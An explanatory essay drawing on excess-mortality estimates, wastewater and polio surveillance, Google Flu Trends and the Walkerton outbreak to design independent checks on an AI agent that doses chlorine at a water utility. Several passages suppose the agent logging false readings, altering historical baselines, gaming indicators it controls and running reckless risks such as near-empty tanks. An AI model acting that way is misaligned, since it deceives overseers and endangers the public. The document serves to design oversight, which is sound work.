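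If the region registers 1,150 deaths this month, the excess is 1,150 − 1,000 = 150, or 15% of the baseline. Statisticians call this percentage the P-score. It allows a rough comparison between places with different populations and age structures. With the plain average as the baseline, the excess would have been 180.

If deaths occur independently of one another, chance alone would almost never produce an excess of 150. The monthly number then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For 1,000 expected deaths that is about 32, so about 95% of ordinary months should have between 937 and 1,063 deaths. The observed 1,150 is 4.7 standard deviations above the baseline.

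However, 32 is the smallest plausible figure for the uncertainty. Deaths are not fully independent, since a cold spell or a bad flu season affects many people at once. The baseline is also an estimate. If it could easily be off by 50, the combined standard deviation is √(32² + 50²), or about 59, and the excess is only 2.5 standard deviations. The excess is still probably real, but a careful analyst would want to see next month's figure.

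If the region reported 50 deaths from the disease, its 150 excess deaths are three times the reported count. It didn't necessarily miss exactly 100 deaths, because excess mortality also includes people who died because hospitals were full or because they were afraid to go to one, and it is reduced by deaths the pandemic prevented. Suppose 30 people died for lack of other care, while flu killed 40 fewer people than usual because people stayed at home. The disease itself then killed 160 people, since 160 + 30 − 40 = 150.

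### What the comparison found

The World Health Organization (WHO) applied this method worldwide. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) estimates 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a 95% interval from 13.23 to 16.58 million. That is 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported.

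Only 100 countries had monthly national figures for deaths from all causes. Europe had them for 51 of its 53 countries and the WHO's Africa region for 6 of 47. For countries with no data, the WHO predicted deaths using information such as reported COVID-19 deaths, test results, containment measures, temperature and diabetes rates. The estimates for these countries therefore rely partly on the reports they are supposed to check. Msemburi and colleagues advise the greatest caution about these countries, although more than half of the total estimated excess comes from observed deaths.

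WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) extends the estimate through 2023, putting excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, against 7.0 million reported. In 2020 there was nearly one additional death for each reported one, and by 2023 there were about nine. The WHO attributes the later gap largely to underreporting as testing declined. The share of deaths captured by the reports fell sharply in three years, which shows the risk of calibrating a self-report once and then relying on it.

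The worldwide ratio hides great differences between countries. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compiled registered deaths from 103 countries and territories and predicted a baseline for each from its 2015–2019 trend and seasonal pattern. A selection of their results, rounded as they published them:

| Country | Data until | Reported COVID-19 deaths | Excess deaths | Ratio |
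|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | December 2020 | 90 | 9,000 | 100 |
| Nicaragua | August 2020 | 140 | 7,000 | 51 |
| Uzbekistan | March 2021 | 630 | 20,000 | 32 |
| Egypt | November 2020 | 6,600 | 87,000 | 13 |
| Russia | April 2021 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| Mexico | May 2021 | 220,000 | 470,000 | 2.1 |
| United States | June 2021 | 590,000 | 640,000 | 1.1 |
| France | June 2021 | 110,000 | 72,000 | 0.7 |

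Errors in the baseline are far too small to explain a ratio of 100. Karlinsky and Kobak think lockdowns probably suppressed flu and so lowered deaths from other causes, which would explain France's ratio of 0.7 without any invented deaths.

Peru provides the best evidence that a high ratio of excess to reported deaths comes from missed COVID-19 deaths. Its ratio was 2.7 until early June 2021, when the government adopted a broader definition of a COVID-19 death and revised its past figures. The ratio then fell to 1.0, and the weekly correlation between reported and excess deaths rose from 0.87 to 0.99. The old count missed well over half of the deaths but still rose and fell at about the right times. An agent's log could likewise give the wrong chlorine level but still show when the level changed.

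These studies are not fully independent of one another, because Ariel Karlinsky is an author of all three and the WHO drew on the dataset that Karlinsky and Kobak compiled. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* separately puts excess deaths at 5.89 million in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021. The total of about 15.9 million is within the WHO's interval, which gives the WHO's figure some support, although any such estimate has to start from many of the same national registers.

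### Disputes over baselines and causes

The most embarrassing mistake in the WHO's estimates of excess deaths was for Germany, a country with excellent records. The WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths there. It had judged the registration of deaths to be incomplete and scaled up the figures for 2016 to 2018, which made deaths appear to dip in 2019. Its baseline was a spline, a flexible curve, which followed the dip downwards and made the expected number of deaths too low and the excess too high. With unadjusted data and a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000.

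Germany had reported roughly 112,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. The first estimate suggested that it had missed more than 80,000 deaths, while the revised one makes its reporting look quite accurate. An error in the baseline can thus make honest reporting look dishonest. *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* (Ferenci, 2023) reproduced the problem with simulated data to find out when the spline gives poor predictions. However, Msemburi and colleagues found that the spline and the straight line gave similar results on the unadjusted German data, so the scaling contributed at least as much to the error.

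Even when no one makes a mistake, estimates of excess deaths depend on which past years analysts treat as normal. *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021* tests every possible run of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019, 66 in all, for 33 countries. Averaged over all 66 baselines, excess deaths are 4.6 percentage points lower than with 2017–2019 as the baseline. That is a big difference, given that the WHO's estimate of worldwide excess deaths for 2021 was about 18%. The choice of model also matters. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* compares four sets of estimates and finds that three are close together. The fourth, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, is higher in nine of ten countries, and for Denmark it is up to ten times as high as the others.

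The dispute over India's figures was political as well as statistical. The WHO estimated 4.74 million excess deaths there (interval 3.31 to 6.45 million), based on data from 17 of the 36 states and territories. Most estimates for India relied on registration data that journalists had obtained, according to The India Forum (2025). The Indian government questioned the "validity and robustness" of the WHO's models, according to Scroll.in.

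In May 2025, India released registration figures for 2021 showing 10.22 million deaths, up from 8.12 million in 2020, according to Moneylife's *CRS Report Blows Hole in Official COVID-19 Narrative* (2025). *India's True COVID-19 Death Toll in 2021* (2025) estimates from these figures that 2.3 million more people died that year than expected, about seven times the 335,000 COVID-19 deaths reported. For 2020 and 2021 together, Scroll.in gives 3.7 million more registered deaths than in 2018 and 2019, which is within the WHO's interval. Some of that increase may reflect better registration, since many rural deaths used to go unrecorded. Still, one part of the Indian government held records that contradicted another part's count, and the records were not made public for more than three years.

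Turkey went further and stopped publishing its total deaths. Neumayer and Plümper quote Karlinsky's explanation that the government had the numbers but did "not want to explain the discrepancies". They knew of no other country that did this, and they suggest that most governments realised too late that total deaths could expose a false COVID-19 count. The registry's records were separate from the COVID-19 count, but the government that reported the count could also withhold the records.

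Excess mortality also cannot show why people died. Karlinsky and Kobak had to subtract war deaths from the figures for Armenia and Azerbaijan, and they attribute an August 2020 peak in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands to a heat wave. In 2024 the journal *BMJ Public Health* published a study suggesting that excess deaths in Western countries had stayed high after the peak of the pandemic. Opponents of vaccination falsely claimed that the study directly linked these deaths to vaccines. The publisher retracted the study in August 2026, citing misinformation on causes of death and a lack of original work, according to New Vision's *Controversial study on excess deaths during COVID retracted* (2026).

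### Wastewater surveillance

Deaths are registered weeks after the infections that caused them. Sewage can give an earlier signal, because people infected with the coronavirus shed fragments of it in their faeces whether or not they feel ill or take a test.

An automatic sampler at the sewage works typically draws a little water at regular intervals over 24 hours and mixes it, so that the sample represents the whole day. A laboratory concentrates the sample, extracts the genetic material and measures one or two of the virus's genes with PCR, a technique that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Analysts then have to correct for the volume of sewage. Suppose a town of 50,000 people produces 15 million litres of sewage a day, with 20,000 gene copies per litre. That is 6 million copies per person per day. If rain doubles the flow the next day, the concentration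 falls to 10,000 copies per litre even though the same number of people are infected, but the load per person is still 6 million. Results vary from day to day, so analysts usually average over about a week and look at whether the average is rising or falling.

The amount of warning that wastewater gives varies widely. In the Italian region of Veneto, coronavirus levels in wastewater peaked an average of 5.2 days before reported cases did, according to *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy*. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* summarises a Canadian study of Ottawa and Hamilton in which wastewater led new diagnoses by 5 to 10 days before mass vaccination. After mass vaccination, wastewater matched diagnoses more closely but no longer led them. It still led hospital admissions by three or four days.

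The lead was even smaller in a remote community in Alaska between 2022 and 2024. Wastewater and clinic results matched best with a shift of one day, and one notable clinical peak in January 2024 came 8 days before the wastewater peak, so wastewater was a poor source of early warning. It was still a good way to learn whether the virus was present. *Wastewater Respiratory Virus Surveillance in Remote Community, Alaska, USA, 2022–2024* reports that wastewater had a sensitivity of 95.9% compared with weekly clinical results.

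Wastewater's lead over case reports depends on how quickly cases are reported as much as on the sewage. Wastewater looks fast when people wait a week for a test, but the lead disappears if they test at once. Laboratory work also shortens the warning. If a sample shows a rise five days before the case reports do, but the result takes three days, health officials get two days of warning.

Some published lead times are too long. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends* describes a warning window of up to 17 days, but the strongest relationship it found was on the same day. Seventeen days was the longest delay at which the relationship was still statistically significant. Because an epidemic wave lasts for weeks, today's level will be related to the level two weeks later even if wastewater gives no advance warning.

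The result can also depend on which viral gene is measured. In *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics*, one gene was most strongly related to cases 10 days later, while another showed no significant relationship at most of the delays tested. Disagreements between channels can also be hard to interpret. *A One-Year Wastewater-Based Surveillance Study of the Main Human Respiratory Viruses* reports that SARS-CoV-2 rose in a Spanish city's sewage in February and September 2021 with no matching rise in reported cases. Either the sewage data gave two false alarms or clinics missed two small waves, and the two series alone are not enough to determine which.

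Few people now take tests that reach an official count, so there is often no timely case data for wastewater monitoring to anticipate. In 2026, wastewater monitoring is probably more useful as a replacement for missing case reports than as an early warning. It works best for showing whether infections are rising or falling, because converting gene copies into a number of infected people requires assumptions about how much virus each person sheds, which changes with immunity and new variants.

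### The polio background-rate check

All these methods need something to compare with a reported number. Polio programmes have a harder task, because the correct number of cases in most countries is zero, and a country would also report zero if its doctors had stopped looking for them.

The programmes solve this by asking doctors to report every case of acute flaccid paralysis in children under 15, not only polio. In acute flaccid paralysis, the limbs suddenly become weak and limp. Polio causes it, but so do other conditions, such as Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. These other conditions occur everywhere at a fairly steady rate. A working surveillance system should therefore find at least 2 cases of non-polio paralysis a year per 100,000 children, according to *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication*. It should also collect two good stool specimens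 for at least 80% of the cases, taken at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis. An accredited laboratory tests the specimens for poliovirus.

A province with one million children under 15 should report at least 20 cases of non-polio paralysis a year, or 5 a quarter. If the true average is 5 a quarter, the chance of a quarter with no cases is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. If a province reports none, its reporting system has almost certainly failed, and its report of zero polio is very weak evidence that polio is absent. The check uses cases that are sure to occur to test the whole path from a sick child to the laboratory, so nobody needs to know how much polio there is.

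National averages can hide districts that report no cases. In 2024, 25 of 28 high-risk countries met both targets nationally, but only 15 met them in at least 80% of their regions. The programme therefore checks regions separately.

The method is less reliable in small populations. Manyanga, Byabamazima and colleagues (2025) excluded Seychelles from their analysis in *Updates on the polio surveillance action plan's key performance indicators* because it reported no paralysis cases in 2022 or 2023. With roughly 25,000 children, the country should expect about one case in two years, so even if its doctors reported every case, there would be a 37% chance of no cases in that period.

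The background rate can also change. Greece averaged about 17 paralysis cases a year from 2008 to 2019, then reported 7 in 2020, 4 in 2021 and 18 in 2022, according to *Surveillance of Acute Flaccid Paralysis (AFP) in Greece*. Doctors busy with COVID-19 may have reported fewer cases, and *Ethiopia towards polio eradication* notes that testing for paralysis cases fell by 34% worldwide in 2020. But lockdowns reduced other infections, some of which can lead to paralysis, so part of the fall in cases may have been real.

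The utility could use the same check when the agent logs no problems for a month. Suppose storms, cleaning and worn pump parts have normally caused about six brief dips in chlorine a month. If dips still occur at that rate, the chance of a month without any is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. The operators should then check the log if every entry is "on target", unless somebody has recently fixed the pumps.

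### Google Flu Trends

A separate source of data can start out useful and then drift away from what it is supposed to measure. In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches. It didn't depend on clinics sending in reports, and it was faster than the official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically arrived two weeks late.

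Google's engineers built Google Flu Trends by selecting, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by chance. Searches about high school basketball matched well because the basketball season, like the flu season, falls in winter, and the engineers removed such terms by hand. The system then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season, so it seems to have been detecting winter as well as flu.

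Google updated the model in 2009, but the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In early 2013, it predicted more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause than news coverage of a bad flu season, which may have prompted healthy people to search but cannot explain two years of errors. In 2011 Google started to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase searches about flu even when flu itself had not increased. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, which evaluates the 2013–14 season, also attributes the errors to the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports in the model.

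The search data did not depend on the clinics, but they did depend on Google's product decisions, and the people who changed the search engine had no reason to think about flu. The utility could have a similar problem if it used complaints about taste as an indicator of chlorine. A new complaints app might double the number of complaints, or a new phone menu might halve it, even if the water stayed the same.

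The CDC's slow reports revealed the drift in Google Flu Trends. A forecast based only on two-week-old CDC data had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two gave the lowest error, 0.232. Google's estimates still added information that the official data lacked, as long as someone kept correcting them against those data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

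### The CDC's criteria for a surveillance system

The CDC has a standard list of questions for judging whether a surveillance system is any good. Its 2001 guidelines name nine attributes, and evaluators still use them. Bala, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance system in Kebbi State, Nigeria*, for example, applied CDC guidelines to look for gaps in the state's polio reporting. The list also works well for the chlorine samples that the utility's technician takes at customers' taps:

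| Attribute | Meaning | Tap samples at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Easy to understand and run | One technician, some bottles and an outside laboratory |
| Flexibility | Can take on new needs cheaply | The laboratory can test the same water for something else |
| Data quality | Records are complete and valid | Chlorine fades in the bottle, so a late test reads low |
| Acceptability | People are willing to take part | Householders have to let the technician in |
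| Sensitivity | Share of real problems detected | A few taps on a few days miss a dip that lasts an hour |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are real | Stale water in one house can look like a fault at the plant |
| Representativeness | Reflects the whole population | Samples have to include the far ends of the network |
| Timeliness | Delay between event and response | Results take two days |
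| Stability | Keeps running without breakdowns | Sampling stops when the technician is ill |

Improving one attribute can weaken another. Sampling more taps would improve sensitivity and representativeness but make the scheme harder to run. A test kit at the tap would measure the chlorine before it fades and give a result within minutes, but the utility would then rely on its own technician instead of an outside laboratory.

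Sensitivity is the hardest attribute to measure because it requires estimating how many problems went undetected. Epidemiologists sometimes use capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists of cases to estimate how many are missing from both.

The CDC's nine attributes for evaluating public health surveillance systems do not include independence. A country's COVID-19 death count could have been simple, timely, stable and acceptable to every clinic even if a ministry decided which deaths to include. Data quality is the closest attribute to independence, but an evaluator who checks that forms are complete may not ask who could have changed them. Anyone who uses the CDC's list to monitor an AI agent should also ask who could have changed the data.

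### From a country to a single water plant

Several parts of the public-health approach transfer well to the utility. Like death registers, the supplier's chlorine invoices are records that other people keep for their own purposes. The utility can work out what such records should contain if the log is true, and it can treat an unusual lack of reports as a warning.

Counting deaths would not work, however. If about 1% of the utility's 50,000 customers die each year, that is about 42 deaths a month, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. A 15% rise was unmistakable in the region with 1,000 expected deaths, but here it would add only 6 deaths a month, which is within ordinary variation. Over a whole year, the same rise would add 75 deaths to an expected 500 and become visible, but waiting for 75 extra deaths to learn that chlorine was low would be unacceptable. A single plant has to measure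 something closer to the fault, such as the chlorine level.

The utility also has only one agent and one log, so it can't compare its figures with those of similar plants. Tajikistan's figures stood out partly because researchers could apply the same method to a hundred other countries, many of which had ratios near 1. A company that ran the same agent at dozens of plants could compare them, though a flaw common to all the agents might then look normal.

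In other ways, the utility is better placed than the WHO's statisticians, who had to infer an expected number of deaths from past years and argued about which years to use. Much of the utility's baseline can be calculated directly. At the usual dose of 2 milligrams per litre, the plant needs 900 kilograms of chlorine in a 30-day month. If the log reports that dose throughout the month but the plant has used only 600 kilograms, the operators can tell that something is wrong without a statistical model.

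The utility also has authority over the agent, which no outside researcher had over a government. Turkey could withhold its total deaths, and India could delay releasing its own. The utility can decide in advance to deny the agent access to the invoices and the laboratory's results, and to have someone look at them every month.

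## Outcome indicators for water, power and other services

Some records that the utility's agent cannot alter are more useful than others. An outcome indicator measures the service or harm people experience, such as the chlorine level at a customer's tap. An activity indicator measures what the agent did, such as how many dose commands it sent. Other figures describe the model itself, such as its accuracy in predicting chlorine levels or its benchmark score.

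An agent's activity and model figures can all look excellent while the outcome is bad. Suppose an engineer enters a chlorine target of 0.3 mg/L instead of 0.8. The agent predicts the outlet level to within 0.02 mg/L, sends every command on time and hits the target all month, but the water at the taps has far too little chlorine.

Evaluators of AI agents mostly look at the model. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) cites a survey in which around 83% of studies used capability measures, while roughly 30% considered effects on people and roughly 30% considered economic effects. The headline figures from Hwaseong have a similar gap because they leave out the water itself.

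The boundary between activity and outcome is somewhat blurry. A dose command releases chlorine from storage, which leads to chlorine at the plant's outlet, then chlorine at the tap, fewer live germs and finally less illness. Only illness is the harm, but chlorine at the tap still counts as an outcome because it is the protection people receive.

### Choosing an indicator

The most important property of an indicator is how close it is to harm, and this is easy to misjudge. Customers complain about what they can taste, so their complaints can be a poor measure of harm even though they come straight from the people who use the water. In May 2000, Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 5,000 people, had an outbreak of waterborne illness. The town's operators had added less chlorine than required, partly because residents sometimes complained of too much, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The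 Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators*. If a utility judged its agent by complaints about taste, the agent could improve its score by adding too little chlorine.

An indicator also has to arrive in time for someone to act. Whether illness data or water sensors give the earlier warning depends on the hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluates a warning system in Cincinnati that combined 15 water-quality stations with security alarms, complaints and health data. In one simulation, someone put a biological agent into the water at midnight. The water sensors raised an alert at 08:01 and the health data at 20:14. In another, the contaminant was a fast-acting toxic chemical, and the health data gave an alert at about 03:05, before the sensors did at 04:47. People fell ill quickly, but the sensors could not detect the chemical until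 the contaminated water reached a station.

The utility must also be able to attribute a change to the agent. Low chlorine at one tap may mean that water has sat in that house's pipes for days. If chlorine is also low at the plant's outlet, the cause is probably at the plant. A change in the frequency of an electricity grid is much harder to attribute, because frequency depends on the balance of supply and demand across the entire interconnected network, and an agent that runs one substation would barely affect it.

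Finally, the agent should be able to improve the indicator only by improving the service. Tap samples meet this condition if the technician chooses the taps, but not if the agent writes the sampling schedule, because it then knows when to raise the dose. The Walkerton operators distorted sampling in a simpler way, frequently filling bottles at a well and labelling them as coming from elsewhere in the network.

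### Indicators in three sectors

The table applies these criteria to drinking water, electricity and hospitals. The hospital rows assume an agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

| Indicator | Who collects it | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water: chlorine in tap samples | Technician or outside laboratory | Minutes with a test kit, two days with the laboratory | Misses short dips between samples |
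| Water: complaints | Call-centre staff | Hours | Customers cannot taste most germs, and may prefer too little chlorine |
| Water: illness | Hospitals, ambulance services and poison centres | Hours for a fast poison, days or weeks for an infection | Stomach illness has many other causes |
| Electricity: grid frequency | Independent recorders at ordinary outlets | Seconds | Rarely points to one company or agent |
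| Electricity: voltage | Independent sensors in homes and businesses | Minutes | Covers only places that have a sensor |
| Electricity: outages | Customers' smart meters | Minutes to hours | Coverage is uneven, and the company's own agent may process the data |
| Hospitals: unplanned returns within 72 hours | Admissions staff | Three days | Misses patients who go to another hospital |
| Hospitals: deaths within 30 days | Death registry | A month or more | Depends heavily on how ill the patients were |

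A water utility may already collect much of this. US federal regulations (eCFR, *Analytical and monitoring requirements*) require utilities that treat river water to measure chlorine at least wherever and whenever they test the network for coliforms, bacteria that can indicate contamination. The Louisiana Department of Health's *TCR Chlorine Site Chart* lists 63 chlorine measurements a month for a system that serves 41,001 to 50,000 people. The example utility would therefore get about two readings a day from across the town.

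The federal rules also require utilities to calibrate continuous chlorine analysers against a hand sample at least every five days, unless the state approves another procedure. This check could catch the wrongly scaled controller described earlier, but only if the technician compares the hand sample with the number on the operators' screen rather than the analyser's own display.

Complaints and health data cover different hazards. Of the 17 contaminants in the Cincinnati simulations, EPA gives a complaint threshold for only six, presumably because people would not notice the others. Health data could reveal 15 of the 17 before they reached a critical concentration, and the two exceptions were nuisance chemicals. But the simulations covered deliberate contamination, which has more noticeable effects than a month of slightly low chlorine.

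Anyone with an outlet can measure the electricity supply. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Grid-wide performance monitoring* describes a network of more than 300 recorders that measure frequency and voltage many times a second at ordinary 120-volt outlets across the United States.

*Speaking Truth to Power* (Klugman, 2021) describes a network of outlet sensors in homes and businesses in Accra, Ghana, which didn't need the power company's permission or engineers. The outage rates from the sensors matched the company's for high- and medium-voltage lines. For the low-voltage lines that serve individual customers, the company's figures for the Achimota district in September 2018 were 166 times lower than those from the sensors.

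The gap may come from how the company collected its data rather than from dishonesty. The company had automatic monitoring on its high-voltage network and part of its medium-voltage network, and most people in one district did not call to report outages. Its figures were good where it had instruments but almost worthless where it relied on phone calls. An agent that wrote the company's monthly outage report from the same data would repeat the error. The GridWatch network grew to more than 1,300 sensors with readings every two minutes, according to nLine's *GridWatch Public Data*. Klugman co-founded nLine, so these two sources are not independent of each other.

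### Weighing the chlorine

A set of scales can test the agent's log without measuring any water quality. One milligram per litre is the same as one gram per cubic metre. Suppose that on a winter day, when demand is low and the river is clean, the agent reports a dose of 1 mg/L in 10,000 cubic metres of water. That needs 10,000 grams, or 10 kilograms, of chlorine. But a separate scale under the chlorine store shows that the plant used only 7 kilograms. The average dose was therefore:

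7,000 g ÷ 10,000 m³ = 0.7 g/m³ = 0.7 mg/L

The scale alone cannot identify the cause. The dosing pump may be worn, the agent may have logged its command instead of the result, or the flow meter may read too high. If only 7,000 cubic metres passed through the plant, the dose really was 1 mg/L. The volume therefore has to come from a meter that the agent cannot alter; otherwise, the agent could make the figures agree by changing the volume reading.

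A hand test at the outlet helps separate these explanations. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Drinking Water Operator Certification Training* explains that the dose equals the chlorine demand (the amount that reacts with material in the water) plus the residual that remains. If the winter river uses up 0.2 mg/L, a dose of 1.0 leaves 0.8 and a dose of 0.7 leaves 0.5. A hand test of 0.5 supports the scale reading, while 0.8 suggests a problem with the scale or the flow meter. A correct weight isn't enough, because demand can change. If heavy rain raises it to 0.9 mg/L, the plant can use exactly 10 kilograms and still send out water with almost no protection.

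The scale also gives only an average. The 7 kilograms could mean 0.7 mg/L all day, or the full 1 mg/L for about 17 hours and nothing for the other seven.

The scale's precision also limits this check. Rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature require scales that can measure steps of 0.5% of the load, which is 5 kilograms for a load of 1,000 kilograms. If operators expect daily use of 10 kilograms and the true figure is 7, the scale could show either 5 or 10, so they might not notice the difference. After a week, the gap has grown to 21 kilograms and is easy to see. The utility can either wait a week or get a reliable daily check by weighing only the small cylinder in use.

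Some places already collect much of this data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chlorination Operating Records* requires daily reports of the water pumped, the chlorine fed, the calculated dose and the residual. But if the agent fills in all four figures, their agreement is very weak evidence that they are accurate.

Walkerton's operating sheets had this weakness. The operators nearly always recorded a chlorine residual of 0.5 mg/L or more, and most of these entries were fictitious. They also invented some entries for the chlorine used in the previous 24 hours. Nine readings that government inspectors took in 1991, 1995 and 1998 ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 mg/L and averaged 0.27. The Walkerton Inquiry calls them the only objective evidence of how much chlorine the operators actually added. Even these readings were probably higher than usual, because the operators knew about each inspection roughly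 a week ahead. In 1979, 21 years before the outbreak, an inspector first noticed a mismatch between the sheet, which showed 0.5 mg/L, and the measured residual of 0.3.

### Building a baseline

The expected chlorine weight can be calculated, but most indicators need a baseline from data, as excess mortality does. The simplest source is the utility's own history. Suppose chlorine at the taps averaged 0.60 mg/L last July, before the utility deployed the agent, and 0.52 mg/L this July. The agent may have caused the drop, but a hotter July could also explain it, because chlorine fades faster in warm water.

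A similar site without the agent can help separate the two causes. If a neighbouring town on the same river went from 0.58 to 0.54 mg/L, the weather probably accounts for a drop of about 0.04. The utility's drop was 0.08, which leaves about 0.04 unexplained. Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the agent, which the utility can roughly check by seeing whether their readings moved together in earlier years.

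The comparison site has to be similar to the site being monitored. Berkouwer, in *The economics of reliability in Accra, Ghana*, cites a 2013 survey in which Ghanaian firms reported an average of more than 700 hours of power outages a year, against 1.5 hours for US firms. A US city would not work as a baseline for Accra. The study instead compares places within Accra where power quality differed, either because of an experiment or almost by chance.

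If an AI agent can correct old values in the historian, it can change the historical baseline as well as the current reading, so the utility should store a copy of the old values before switching the agent on. A baseline that always uses the latest 12 months can also hide a gradual change. If the agent lets chlorine fall by 0.01 mg/L every month, the baseline falls too, and the current value never looks far from normal.

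A company with many plants can measure the agent's effect better by staggering the rollout. Suppose it has 24 plants and gives the agent to six of them each quarter, in random order. The plants still without the agent serve as comparisons: 18 in the first quarter, 12 in the second, six in the third and none in the fourth. Hot weather would lower chlorine at all the plants at about the same time. If chlorine falls at each group in the quarter when that group gets the agent, the agent is very likely the cause.

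The random order matters because managers might otherwise start with their best-run plants, where any agent would look good. The company loses its comparison group once the rollout is complete, so it should keep a few plants on the old controls or stagger each later update of the agent in the same way. Updates need testing too, because a new version of a language model can behave quite differently from the one the company tested.

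The example utility has only one plant, so it cannot stagger the agent's introduction across plants. It could instead switch between the agent and its old controls in random order, a few weeks at a time. Water takes time to travel through the pipes, so data from the first days after each switch would reflect the previous controller. In the Cincinnati simulations, contaminated water stayed in the network for an average of 5.3 days. That network served about 760,000 people, and a town of 50,000 may need less time, but dropping the first week of data from each period would be a sensible precaution. Switching would also give operators regular practice at running the plant without the agent.

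### Pooling sites to find a small shared fault

An agent that runs at many sites can make the same small mistake at all of them. Suppose a new version adds slightly too little chlorine. At each plant, average monthly tap chlorine normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.04 mg/L, and the fault lowers it by 0.02 mg/L, or half a standard deviation. Nobody at a single plant would notice, because chance alone produces a drop at least that large in about 31% of months.

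Pooling makes the fault visible. If the company expresses each plant's result as a number of standard deviations from its baseline and averages the results from n independent plants, the standard deviation of that average is 1/√n. For 25 plants it is 1/√25 = 0.2. The shared shift is still 0.5, so the z-score, the number of standard deviations from the expected value, is:

z = 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5

A drop this large would occur by chance in only about 0.6% of months. The company needs a separate rule for when a score should raise an alarm, especially if it checks every month. Because all 25 plants have the same fault, the company must also compare each plant with a baseline from before the new version or from plants not running that version.

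The calculation depends heavily on the plants being independent. If they share some weather, so that the correlation between any two plants is ρ, the standard deviation of the average becomes √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). A correlation of 0.1 raises it from 0.2 to 0.37 and cuts the z-score from 2.5 to 1.4. Adding more plants barely helps, because at that correlation the z-score cannot exceed 0.5/√0.1, or about 1.6.

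Comparing plants that use the agent with plants that don't can remove the effect of shared weather. With 25 plants in each group and the same correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is √(2 × 0.9/25) = 0.27, and the z-score rises to 1.9. With 100 plants in each group, it reaches 3.7. A company with a few dozen plants could therefore miss this fault for several months, though it would accumulate evidence each month.

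Pooling can also hide a serious fault at one plant. If chlorine drops by three standard deviations at just one of the 25 plants, the average drops by only 0.12 standard deviations, so the company needs to look at the individual plants too.

### Good results from reckless operation

Outcome indicators can look fine while an agent takes large risks. Suppose the utility's agent saves electricity by letting the town's storage tank run almost empty every night before refilling it. The taps work, the chlorine level is right and the power bill falls, but if a water main bursts while the tank is low, the town has almost no reserve.

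Walkerton's operators ran a similar risk, following improper practices for more than 20 years. They were confident enough in the water to drink it untreated at the wells. A count of stomach illness might well have looked normal for most of that period, but the chlorine level would have shown the danger because it measured the town's remaining protection against future contamination.

The utility therefore needs to monitor its safety margins, such as the lowest tank level each night and the number of working pumps. These are not outcome indicators, because customers do not experience them directly, but a float gauge in the tank can be just as independent of the agent as a tap sample.

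### Slow equipment wear

Wear creates a similar problem over a longer period. To avoid peak electricity rates, the agent might start and stop a pump 12 times a day instead of twice. If the pump can survive 20,000 starts, its life falls from about 27 years to less than five. For the first four years, water pressure is normal and the savings on electricity make the agent look successful.

A mechanical counter on the pump would show the extra starts within a day. The power company's meter can also reveal some kinds of wear. If pumping one cubic metre used to take 0.50 kilowatt-hours and now takes 0.56 at the same pressure, the pumps have probably become less efficient. Managers could also subtract the expected cost of wear from the electricity savings each month, so that the agent's results reflect the wear years before a pump breaks.

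### Rare disasters

Some harms are so rare that a utility learns almost nothing by waiting for them to happen. As in the polio check, the chance of no disasters in T years at a rate of λ per year is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% at λ ≈ 3/T, so after T years without a disaster, the utility can rule out only rates above 3/T with 95% confidence. Showing that an agent causes fewer than one disaster per 1,000 plant-years would take 3,000 plant-years without any, or 120 years with 25 plants.

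The evaluation of Cincinnati's contamination warning system had this problem. It lasted from January 2008 to June 2010, and no contamination occurred. By the same formula, two and a half years without an incident could rule out only rates above 1.2 incidents a year. EPA therefore simulated 2,015 contamination incidents, and the system detected 98% of them. Most of the 44 it missed involved a contaminant with no acute health effects. Staff also practised in 19 drills and two full-scale exercises.

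Simulations are a good substitute. The utility could run the agent on a simulated plant and present it with floods, failed pumps and false sensor readings. But the results are only as good as the model of the plant, and an agent's mistakes are harder to list in advance than 17 contaminants. The utility could also count near misses at the real plant. If chlorine was below a warning level for two hours last year and 30 hours this year, the risk has probably grown, even if nobody has fallen ill.

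### When process monitoring is better

Process monitoring checks each of the agent's actions before the results appear. It is the better choice when harm is quick, irreversible or rare. If the agent commands a chlorine dose of 20 mg/L, the controller should block the command, because a tap sample would reveal the overdose only after the water had reached people. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

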